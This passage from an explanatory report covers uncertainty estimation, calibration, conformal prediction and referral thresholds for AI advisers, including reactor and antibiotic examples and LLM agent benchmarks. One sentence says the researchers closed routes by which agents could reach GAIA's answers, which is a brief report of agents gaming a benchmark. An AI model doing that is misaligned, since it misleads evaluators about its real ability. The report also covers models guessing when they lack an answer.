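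These scores somewhat overstate the methods' performance. The researchers used the test data to choose the error threshold that separates good predictions from bad ones, partly to maximize the AUROC. The 11,578 test predictions also came from only 14 accidents. But all the methods scored over 0.9 even before the researchers adjusted the threshold, so the uncertainty estimates were clearly informative about the errors.

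### Splitting the total variance

If each of M networks predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², the engineer can separate noise from disagreement:

total variance = average of the σ² values + average of (μ − μ̄)²

Here μ̄ is the mean of all the predictions. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Take five models that each state a standard deviation of 3°C, in two different accidents:

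| | Familiar accident | Unfamiliar accident |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (°C) | 640, 642, 645, 641, 642 | 610, 655, 690, 630, 665 |
| Mean (°C) | 642 | 650 |
| Aleatoric variance | 9 | 9 |
| Epistemic variance | 2.8 | 770 |
| Total variance | 11.8 | 779 |
| Total standard deviation (°C) | about 3.4 | about 28 |

In the familiar accident, the predictions differ from their mean by −2, 0, 3, −1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so the variance of the five predictions is 14/5 = 2.8. The aleatoric variance is 3² = 9 in both accidents because every model outputs a standard deviation of 3°C for each.

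The two means are only 8°C apart, so an operator who saw nothing else would treat the accidents much alike. In the unfamiliar accident, however, one of the five models predicts 690°C, which is over the safety limit of 685°C. If the five models are equally likely to be right, the chance of passing the limit is about 19%. Someone who kept only the mean and standard deviation and assumed a normal curve would calculate about 10%, so it is worth storing all five predictions. Because five is a small sample, the choice of formula also matters. Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians often do to estimate a spread, would raise the epistemic variance from 770 to 962.5.

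A system that chooses among options, such as an antibiotic adviser, outputs probabilities instead of temperatures, so engineers replace variance with entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the models' individual entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Suppose two models both give drug A a 50% chance of being the right choice and drug B the other 50%. The total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model gives A 99% and the other gives B 99%, the averaged probabilities are still 50% each and the total is still one bit, but 0.92 bits of it are epistemic.

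### The dispute over separating the two kinds

Critics such as Gillis and Trappenberg call this split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and inputs the engineer chooses. For example, two accidents with identical sodium temperatures might have different fuel temperatures. A version of NAMAC's network that received sodium temperatures but no pump speeds would have to treat that difference as noise. More data of the same kind would not remove the noise, but adding pump speed to the inputs might remove it completely.

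Gillis and Trappenberg also cite a 2023 critique by Wimmer and colleagues, which found that the entropy version of the formulas can miss disagreement between models that each spread their probability widely. For example, if one model gives three drugs probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, the models prefer different drugs, yet only about 0.1 of the total 1.58 bits of uncertainty counts as epistemic.

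In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the split too crude for language models. They would replace it with four sources of uncertainty: an ambiguous input, uncertain model weights, the spread of probabilities over the next word, and the random choice of a word from that spread. A developer could act on these separately, for example by rewriting an ambiguous prompt.

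The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does have a definite meaning once the engineer has fixed the model and its inputs. The variance formula is then exact for a mixture of normal distributions. In 2023, Sale and colleagues proposed that a proper measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall to zero when only one model remains plausible and grow as the plausible models spread out. Other researchers designed prior networks to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training on deliberately unfamiliar examples as well as ordinary ones. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these networks allow a clean separation, though this relies on the unfamiliar examples resembling those that turn up in use.

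The critics seem right that the split is not a fact about the reactor. It would be a mistake to read the 9 in the table as noise that nobody could ever reduce, and in the unfamiliar accident it is doubtful even as an estimate, because all five models are extrapolating. But the split is still a reasonable guide for an engineer deciding whether to collect more data or buy better sensors for a particular network, and the NAMAC results suggest that the epistemic part is also a good warning of large errors.

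### Uncertainty signals from language models

Training five separate copies of a large language model would usually be too expensive, and a hospital that rents access to one cannot do it at all. Researchers have therefore developed signals that need only one model. They differ mainly in how much access they require:

| Signal | Access | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's internal probabilities | None |
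| Stated confidence | Outside only | A few more words, or one more question |
| Agreement among samples | Outside only | Several complete answers |
| Agreement in meaning | Outside only, or internal probabilities in some versions | Several answers, plus a second model to compare them |
| Probe of internal activations | The model's internal activations | Training on answers already marked right or wrong |

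**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Twenty tokens at 95% each give only 36%, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. Many methods therefore take an average per token (95% here). A harder problem is that these probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "Ceftriaxone, 1 g daily" and "1 g of ceftriaxone once a day" are the same advice, but each gets only part of that advice's total probability.

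**Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. In one version, the model lists several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. Another version scores hedging phrases such as "I am not very sure". Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that the result may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether the answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True". This requires access to the model's internals.

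**Agreement among samples.** The user asks the model the same question several times, with random word choice turned on, and checks how often the answers match. This resembles an ensemble, except that all the answers come from one set of weights.

**Agreement in meaning.** Answers in different words may give the same advice, so semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. A second model compares pairs of answers, and two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose seven of ten answers recommend amoxicillin, two doxycycline and one azithromycin, all in different words. The entropy of the three groups is 1.16 bits. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, and would hide that most of them agree.

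A **probe** is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. It runs quickly, but it needs training examples labeled as correct or incorrect and may not carry over to other kinds of question. Related methods measure how far the internal representation of an input lies from those of familiar inputs. There is less comparative evidence for these approaches, and none of the 16 methods that Ou and colleagues compared on direct answers was a trained probe.

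### Which signals work best on single questions

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that work from outside, on four models from 2025: two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They drew 500 questions from each of four sets and took five samples wherever a method needed several. These are the average AUROCs for stated confidence on the three sets with free-form answers:

| Form of stated confidence | One answer | Five samples combined |
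|---|---|---|
| A number after some reasoning | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two candidate answers with a number each | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Probabilities over several candidates | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Hedging phrases | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.76 on the same sets, and the best method that used only agreement scored 0.78. Asking once for probabilities over several candidates was therefore about as good as comparing five answers, and took far less computing. Combining the two did better than either alone. No method was best everywhere. An AUROC of 0.83 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence about one time in six.

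Ou and colleagues reached a different ranking with 21 methods, some of which need internal access. Their five models were older or smaller, and the tasks were trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two measures of agreement in meaning did best overall, but when the smallest Qwen3 model had to answer without showing its working, they scored about 0.70 on trivia and 0.46 on mathematics. The 0.46 is imprecise because nearly all of the model's mathematics answers were wrong, but it provides no evidence that agreement was useful there. A hospital should test any of these signals on its own model and questions before relying on it.

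### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. It may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and an error at any step can spoil the result. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether the usual signals of uncertainty still work for agents. Five models attempted 478 tasks, most of which simulated customer service for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. The researchers ran each task once, then three more times to measure agreement.

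| Signal | Extra cost per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The agent's assessment of its own record | One call | 0.69 |
| Agreement on which tools to use | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement on the outcome, as judged by another model | Three more runs and three calls | 0.69 |
| Agreement in the closing message | Three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.60 |

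These averages use the highest-scoring version of each signal for each model and set of tasks, so a developer who had to choose a version in advance would do worse. Token probabilities were especially erratic. Of 240 results, 91 were below 0.5, which means a confident agent was more likely to have failed. For one model on the telephone tasks, averaging over all steps gave a score of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23.

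Self-assessment can work much better on other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions, using five open-weight models. The confidence that the agents stated after the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. On the two models for which the researchers also compared eight complete runs per question, this stated confidence usually predicted correctness better than agreement among the runs did.

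The signals are less reliable before a run ends, though. Halfway through, none averaged more than 0.60, and even at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search that the agent is about to drop is weak evidence about the final answer. Stopping agents whenever their confidence fell would therefore end many runs that were going to succeed. Li and colleagues found it better to let the agent finish and restart it if the final confidence was low.

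That advice suits research, where a wasted run costs only money, but not an agent that changes a patient's prescription before it reports its uncertainty. The advice also may not hold for every kind of agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, reports cases where changing the task or test procedure reverses the result.

### Errors that leave the uncertainty low

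All these methods measure variation, so they can miss an error that doesn't vary. Suppose the simulator that produced the training data underestimates the fuel temperature by 20°C. The five models in the familiar accident would still predict about 642°C with a standard deviation of 3.4°C, while the true temperature was 662°C. Adding more networks would not help, because they would all learn from the same simulator. Wang and colleagues treated their simulator's results as true, so their tests, like NAMAC's 2020 demonstration, could not reveal errors in the simulator. They also left out uncertainty about the choice of inputs and the structure of the network.

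Repeated sampling has the same weakness and can make it worse. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) points out that when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer look more certain. For example, if a model chooses the wrong one of two drugs 60% of the time, a majority of 11 samples would favour the wrong drug 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 samples would favour it 98% of the time.

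This happened on the telephone tasks, where one of Bouchard and Chauhan's models succeeded only 11% of the time, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. Agreement on the outcome scored 0.34, meaning the runs in closest agreement tended to be the failures.

A second model can check the first one's answers, but it may make the same mistakes. Mouzouni found that a model approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers when asked once to judge them.

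These methods cannot detect a wrong specification, because they estimate only the uncertainty in the predicted temperature. If a plant loads a new type of fuel that must stay under 640°C and nobody updates the limit of 685°C, the forecast of 642°C may be accurate and all five models may agree on it, but the recommended action would still let the fuel overheat.

Corrupted input is a partial exception. If a sensor suddenly reads zero, the input is unlike the networks' training data, and the epistemic uncertainty may well rise. A wrong but plausible value gives no such warning. Suppose a nurse reads 154 from a scale set to pounds and enters it in a field that expects kilograms. The adviser then receives a weight of 154 kg for a patient who weighs 70 kg. The training data include heavy patients, so there is no particular reason for the uncertainty to rise, and a dose proportional to weight would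 be 2.2 times too high. A check against the patient's previous weight would be more likely to catch this error than an ensemble would.

Faults in the surrounding code can occur after the uncertainty calculation as well as before it. For example, the ranking step might number the actions from zero while the program that sends NAMAC's advice to the screen numbers them from one. The operator would then see the wrong action, perhaps 110% pump speed instead of 150%, next to an uncertainty estimate that is correct for the action the system chose.

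## Checking whether the uncertainty estimates can be believed

An uncertainty estimate can respond to the right cases and still be too large or too small, as dropout's estimates were in the NAMAC tests. Engineers therefore compare the estimates with actual results on cases outside the training data and check for two properties, either of which a system can have without the other. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong outputs above right ones.

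### Calibration tables and expected calibration error

Suppose that the antibiotic adviser states its confidence in each of 1,000 recommendations, and pharmacists then mark them right or wrong. Grouping the recommendations by stated confidence gives a calibration table:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 100% | 600 | 95% | 540 (90%) | 5 points |
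| 80% to 90% | 250 | 85% | 200 (80%) | 5 points |
| 60% to 80% | 100 | 70% | 60 (60%) | 10 points |
| Under 60% | 50 | 50% | 30 (60%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.75 percentage points

The adviser is overconfident in the first three groups and underconfident in the last, but the ECE does not distinguish between the two. The ECE also depends on where the assessor draws the boundaries between groups. The gap in the smallest group may be due to chance, because with 50 cases the standard error of the accuracy is about 7 percentage points.

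A group's average can hide a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in part of the group. The 540 right answers in the top group might be 300 out of 300 on the general ward and 240 out of 300 in intensive care. Doctors in intensive care would then see an average confidence of 95% on advice that is right 80% of the time.

### Why a calibrated score can be useless

The next table shows ten recommendations, seven of them right, with two different confidence scores.

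| Recommendation | Result | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | Right | 70% | 97% |
| 3 | Wrong | 70% | 94% |
| 4 | Right | 70% | 98% |
| 5 | Right | 70% | 96% |
| 6 | Wrong | 70% | 90% |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 99% |
| 8 | Right | 70% | 98% |
| 9 | Wrong | 70% | 92% |
| 10 | Right | 70% | 97% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since it is always 70% and 70% of the answers are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. But a doctor with time to check three of the ten answers couldn't use Score A to choose which ones. Score B averages 96%, so its ECE is 26 points with all ten answers in one group, but a doctor who checked the three answers with the lowest scores would catch all three errors.

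AUROC, the ranking measure used in the previous section, is 1 for Score B, because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. It is 0.5 for Score A, with ties counting as half.

The Brier score takes account of both properties. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Score A gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Score B gets 0.254, which is worse, although it is the more useful of the two. If the assessor groups together all answers with the same stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

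Brier score = miscalibration − separation + p(1 − p)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct in each group. Separation is the variance of that share across the groups, and p is the overall share correct. Score A gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 and Score B gives 0.254 − 0.21 + 0.21. Score B's penalty therefore comes entirely from miscalibration, which a developer can repair by relabelling the scores. Relabelling can't make Score A informative, because it is the same for every case.

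The p(1 − p) part also makes Brier scores hard to compare between tasks. A system that is right 99.9% of the time and always states 99.9% gets a score of about 0.001, which looks excellent but doesn't help users find the one error in 1,000.

### What recalibration can repair

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) includes a real case close to Score A. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, made 554 placements in a collaborative task and got 296 of them right (53%). Its internal probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. The researchers applied temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities by one adjustable amount:

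| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 97% | 53% |
| ECE | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The average confidence now matches the actual accuracy, but the confidence scores are no better at separating correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Even the improved Brier score is poor, since stating 53% confidence every time would have scored 0.249.

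Better discrimination usually requires a better signal. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' stated confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. Developers who want to send hard questions to a stronger model would prefer to identify them before paying for an answer, but in this case the model's early confidence predicted its success no better than chance.

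An AUROC also depends on which cases the assessor compares. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models judged their own progress on physical tasks. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 when all runs were pooled. Within single runs, most models could still rank their judgments to some extent, but Gemini was close to chance. A pooled score may largely reflect the difference between easy and hard tasks, which is little help to an operator in the middle of one accident who wants to know which step to doubt.

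### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Recalibration corrects the average confidence but doesn't guarantee anything about the next case. Conformal prediction does, though the guarantee is narrower than it first appears. The split version, which holds back some data for this purpose, works as follows for a fuel temperature forecast with an allowed miss rate of 10%:

1. Engineers finish training the network and set aside 99 accidents that played no part in it.
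2. They run the network on each one and record the size of the error in its forecast.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. The rule is to multiply one more than the number of errors by 0.9 and round up, so 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that this error is 12°C.
4. For each new accident, they report the forecast plus or minus 12°C.

A forecast of 664°C becomes a range of 652°C to 676°C, which is below the safety limit of 685°C.

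The reason for using 100 rather than 99 is that the new accident also has an error, as yet unknown. If the new accident is of the same sort as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. In symbols, with α for the allowed miss rate,

P(true value lies in the reported range) ≥ 1 − α.

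This probability is called conformal coverage. The guarantee holds for any network and any pattern of errors, because a bad network gets a wide range. It requires only that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one operational profile are exchangeable.

The same method works for a choice among drugs. It then outputs a set of drugs instead of a range of temperatures, and the set contains the right drug at least 90% of the time.

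### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over cases. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pump accidents, 950 gradual and 50 abrupt. The reported ranges contain the true temperature in 890 of the gradual accidents (94%) and ten of the abrupt ones (20%). Conformal coverage is exactly 90%, yet the range is little use when a pump stops suddenly. Similarly, a doctor can't read a 90% set as a 90% chance for a particular patient, who may belong to a group in which the sets usually miss the correct answer.

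Engineers can reduce the problem by letting the range vary from one accident to another. They divide each held-out error by the network's own standard deviation for that accident and sort the ratios instead. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, the familiar accident in the previous section, with a standard deviation of 3.4°C, gets a range of ±6°C. The unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 28°C, gets ±50°C, so its range runs from 600°C to 700°C and crosses the safety limit. This helps only if the standard deviation discriminates well, growing when the errors do.

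The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of held-out cases. With 99 cases, the conformal coverage that a particular set produces varies with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a team could easily end up with 87%. Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, offer a stricter promise for systems that return a list of items, such as search results. Their procedure starts with very short lists and lengthens them for as long as

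average share of bad items in the held-out lists + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

stays below the limit α. The chance that the true share exceeds α is then less than δ. The extra certainty costs data. With δ at 10% and 1,000 held-out cases, the second term is 3.4 points, so a limit of 10% requires an observed share below 6.6%. With 99 cases the term alone is 10.8 points, and this version of the test could never certify a 10% limit.

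Ordinary conformal prediction also needs many cases to support a low miss rate. With n held-out cases, the lowest miss rate that gives a finite range is 1/(n + 1). A miss rate of 0.002, the target derived earlier for the reactor adviser, would need at least 499 accidents. Each accident counts as one case, however many readings it has, because readings taken seconds apart in one accident are not exchangeable with those from a new accident. The 11,578 predictions in the second NAMAC test came from 14 accidents, so they could support a miss rate no lower than 1/15, or 6.7%.

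An adviser like NAMAC can break exchangeability by recommending the action with the lowest forecast peak, since an action may be chosen partly because its forecast is too low. Forecast errors collected from all the actions would then be a poor guide to the error for the action the operator sees, so engineers should calibrate only on the errors for recommended actions.

### Certifying a model from the outside

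Mouzouni's certification method, published in February 2026 and revised that November, applies split conformal prediction to models whose internal workings the user cannot see. The user asks the model each question several times, say ten, groups identical answers and ranks the groups by frequency. For a set of questions with known answers, the user records the rank of the highest-ranked acceptable answer. The method uses these ranks in place of the temperature errors.

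The main output is a "reliability level", the number of questions on which the model's most frequent answer was acceptable, divided by the total number of questions plus one. If that answer is acceptable on 474 of 500 questions, the level is 474/501, or 94.6%. Mouzouni tested five models on five benchmarks, though not in every combination. The levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on general knowledge questions to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

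The level is an estimate of the system's success rate, not a guaranteed minimum. In Mouzouni's analysis, it overstated the true rate 40% to 47% of the time, as one would expect of a fair estimate. A hospital with a minimum standard should use the 95% lower bounds, which were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the levels. Because the level describes how a whole system performs on a fixed task, it is closer to a failure rate than to a measure of doubt about one answer.

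The method guarantees less about single answers. With a 10% miss rate, the set of top-ranked answers either contains an acceptable one or is flagged to warn that the right answer may not be among the samples. Suppose the calibration questions show that the set must include the top two answers. Whenever all ten samples agree, there is no second answer, so the method raises the flag. A weak model's most consistent answers would then all carry the warning, and the user would learn little about any of them.

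Sampling costs money, so Mouzouni also looked for a rule for stopping early once the most frequent answer was clear. At 95% confidence, the rule could not stop sampling before 53 samples, so it saves no money for a user who planned on ten. The experiments covered only single questions, although the paper's title refers to AI agents. The user also needs questions with marked answers that resemble those the system will be asked.

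### Calibration, discrimination and consistency in AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They scored 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on twelve metrics: four of consistency, three of robustness to faults and rewording, three of predictability (calibration, AUROC and Brier score) and two of safety. They tested the agents on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and on the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. Each agent attempted every task five times and, after finishing, rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

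Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat and in some of the newest models got worse. Rabanser and colleagues point out that on GAIA, the newer models estimate their success rate more accurately but are no better at identifying which tasks they will get wrong. This moves them closer to Score A in the ten-row table.

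Two OpenAI models released about four months apart illustrate this. The figures come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results:

| | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
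| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

On GAIA, the newer model completed almost twice as many tasks and its ECE was about a third lower, but it was slightly worse at ranking its successes above its failures. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most accurate of the 15 agents completed 80% of its tasks, but its AUROC was 0.54, tied for the lowest.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. For a task with success rate p over the five runs, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all five results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, so it had both successes and failures on between 42% and 63% of the tasks, compared with between 18% and 27% on τ-bench. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in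 ordinary use.

After the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with errors in their answer keys, 26 of the original 50 remained, so small differences on that benchmark mean little. Removing them made the agents look better calibrated, because a confident agent appears overconfident when a faulty key marks its right answer wrong. For the final version of the study, the researchers also closed several routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers and corrected the formula for outcome consistency, so figures from the early drafts are out of date. The newest of the 15 models date from April and May 2026.

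Other tests also show that a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of 300 questions correctly than a much smaller open model, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

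### How often current models guess

A user often sees only an answer or a refusal, with no confidence figure. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how models choose between answering and refusing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions that a model tried to answer instead of refusing, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

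Developers can change this behaviour quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Later rates are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed, added and revised test questions in October. On the revised test, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But a user can't tell from a model's accuracy how often it guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

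A model with a higher guessing rate can still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 50% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions and the second to 6%. A hospital would need to measure both accuracy and guessing rate on its own questions to know how many wrong answers its doctors would see.

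### What distribution shift does to the estimates

All these checks assume that future cases resemble the test cases. In a distribution shift, the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. The simplest form is a change in the mix of cases. In the example with 1,000 pump accidents, 5% were abrupt, and conformal coverage was 20% for those and 94% for the rest. If ageing pumps raise the abrupt share to 20%, overall coverage falls from 90% to about 79% (0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 20%), even though the network is the same and the operator's screen still shows ±12°C.

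Calibration can worsen in the same way. In the antibiotic adviser's top confidence group, half the recommendations were for the general ward, where all were correct, and half were for intensive care, where 80% were correct. If intensive care's share of the group rises to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, while the stated confidence stays at 95%.

A more damaging shift changes the right answer for a given input. If bacteria in the region become resistant to a common drug, patients' records may look the same as before. Nothing in the records would then lower the adviser's confidence, and a measure of how familiar the input looks would not change either.

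NAMAC's 2020 demonstration is a real example of a shift in severity. Its forecasts were sometimes wrongly reassuring in accidents more severe than any in the training data. An uncertainty range based on held-out errors from the milder accidents would have been narrow and would not have revealed this problem.

It can be difficult to tell a shift in the data from a run of hard cases. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) addresses this by comparing language models' results in African languages with their results on English questions selected to be similarly difficult. A hospital could make a similar comparison before attributing a rise in the ECE to a new group of patients.

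### Corrections and what each one needs to know

When the mix of cases changes, engineers can reweight the held-out errors, as Tibshirani and colleagues showed for conformal prediction in 2019. Each error's weight is its type's new share of cases divided by its old share. If abrupt accidents go from 5% to 20% of cases, each of their errors gets a weight of 4, and each error from a gradual accident gets about 0.84. Engineers then take the 90th percentile of the weighted errors, with an allowance for the new case.

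They have to know the new mix or estimate it from recent inputs, but they don't need the outcomes of recent cases. Weighting also makes the held-out set less informative. If five of 99 held-out accidents were abrupt, the weighted set carries about as much information as 67 equally weighted accidents. If none were abrupt, weighting can't help. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed, so it would not correct for drug resistance.

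Online adjustment makes no such assumption. In a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès, the system changes its working miss rate after every case:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last range did not contain the true value and 0 if it did, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next range, and a success raises it from 10% to 10.05%. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if the data keep changing.

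The system needs to learn the true answer soon after each case. At a reactor with one pump accident every two years, it would get only ten corrections in two decades, so the method is useless there. A hospital has many more cases, but its doctors often learn only how the prescribed drug worked, not whether another would have worked better. The long-run average also allows a string of misses just after a sudden change, when doctors most need the warning.

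Recalibrating each subgroup separately helps when a good average hides a poorly calibrated group. The hospital keeps a separate calibration table, or list of held-out errors, for each ward. The 90% guarantee then applies to each ward separately, provided that its future patients resemble its held-out ones. Somebody has to define the groups in advance, and the system must be able to tell which group a new case belongs to. Each group also needs its own marked cases, with at least nine for a 10% miss rate, at least 99 for a 1% miss rate, and many more for a stable result. These cases are hardest to find for rare accident types and rare diseases.

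## Choosing when to pass, hold or refer a recommendation

A doctor can learn from a well-calibrated confidence score that a recommendation has a 3% chance of being wrong, but not whether 3% is low enough to act on. That depends on how serious a mistake would be and on what would happen to the case if the doctor didn't act on the recommendation. The gate's rule for passing a recommendation, holding it or referring it to a fallback must take account of both.

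### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. A referral costs r in time and delay, and the fallback gets the case wrong with probability h. Passing the recommendation has an expected cost of pC. Referring it costs r + hC, because the hospital pays for every review and still suffers an occasional error. Passing is therefore cheaper when

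pC < r + hC, which means p < h + r/C.

Suppose a pharmacist who takes over a case errs 2% of the time, and a review costs 0.5% as much as a wrong prescription. The gate should pass any recommendation with less than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If the pharmacist never erred, the limit would be 0.5%. A hospital with better pharmacists should therefore use a stricter gate for the same adviser.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) credits this idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule as the best strategy when the penalties for errors and rejections are known.

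A reactor operator may have no time for a review, so the fallback may be a shutdown. If a shutdown always prevents overheated fuel and causes 1% as much loss, the gate should pass recommendations with less than a 1% chance of being wrong and shut the reactor down otherwise. With the pharmacist's figures, the loss from referring the case to an operator would be 2.5% of C, so referral would never be the option with the smallest loss.

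The value of h has to describe the cases that the gate refers, which are probably harder than average. If the pharmacist errs on 8% of patients with several interacting drugs, the limit for those patients rises to 8.5%. That limit is uncomfortably high, but a lower one would be worse. The value of p also has to be calibrated. An engineer who used GPT-4.1's stated confidence in the placement task without calibrating it would treat a risk of error close to 50% as 3%.

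### Residual failure rate against pass rate

Engineers can also set the gate from test results, using the score only to rank the recommendations. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The engineer sorts the test cases from highest to lowest confidence, passes a growing share of them and calculates the residual failure rate (the share of passed recommendations that are wrong) at each step. The engineer then plots this rate against the pass rate (the share of all recommendations that pass).

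The table does this for 10,000 imaginary prescriptions. The last column adds up the errors and the referrals, counting each referral as 2.5% of a wrong prescription, as above.

| Confidence rank | Wrong in this group | Pass rate if the gate stops here | Residual failure rate | Total cost, in wrong prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 10 (0.2%) | 50% | 0.20% | 135 |
| 5,001 to 7,000 | 20 (1%) | 70% | 0.43% | 105 |
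| 7,001 to 8,500 | 30 (2%) | 85% | 0.71% | 97.5 |
| 8,501 to 9,500 | 60 (6%) | 95% | 1.26% | 132.5 |
| 9,501 to 10,000 | 100 (20%) | 100% | 2.20% | 220 |

The cost rule's 2.5% limit applies to the next recommendation, whereas the residual failure rate on this curve is an average over all the passed recommendations. That average never reaches 2.5%, so using it to set the threshold would pass everything, including the last 500 prescriptions, which each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The gate should stop after 8,500 prescriptions, where the total cost is lowest, because the next group fails 6% of the time.

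If the pharmacist never erred, each referral would cost only 0.5% of a wrong prescription and the gate should stop after the first 5,000.

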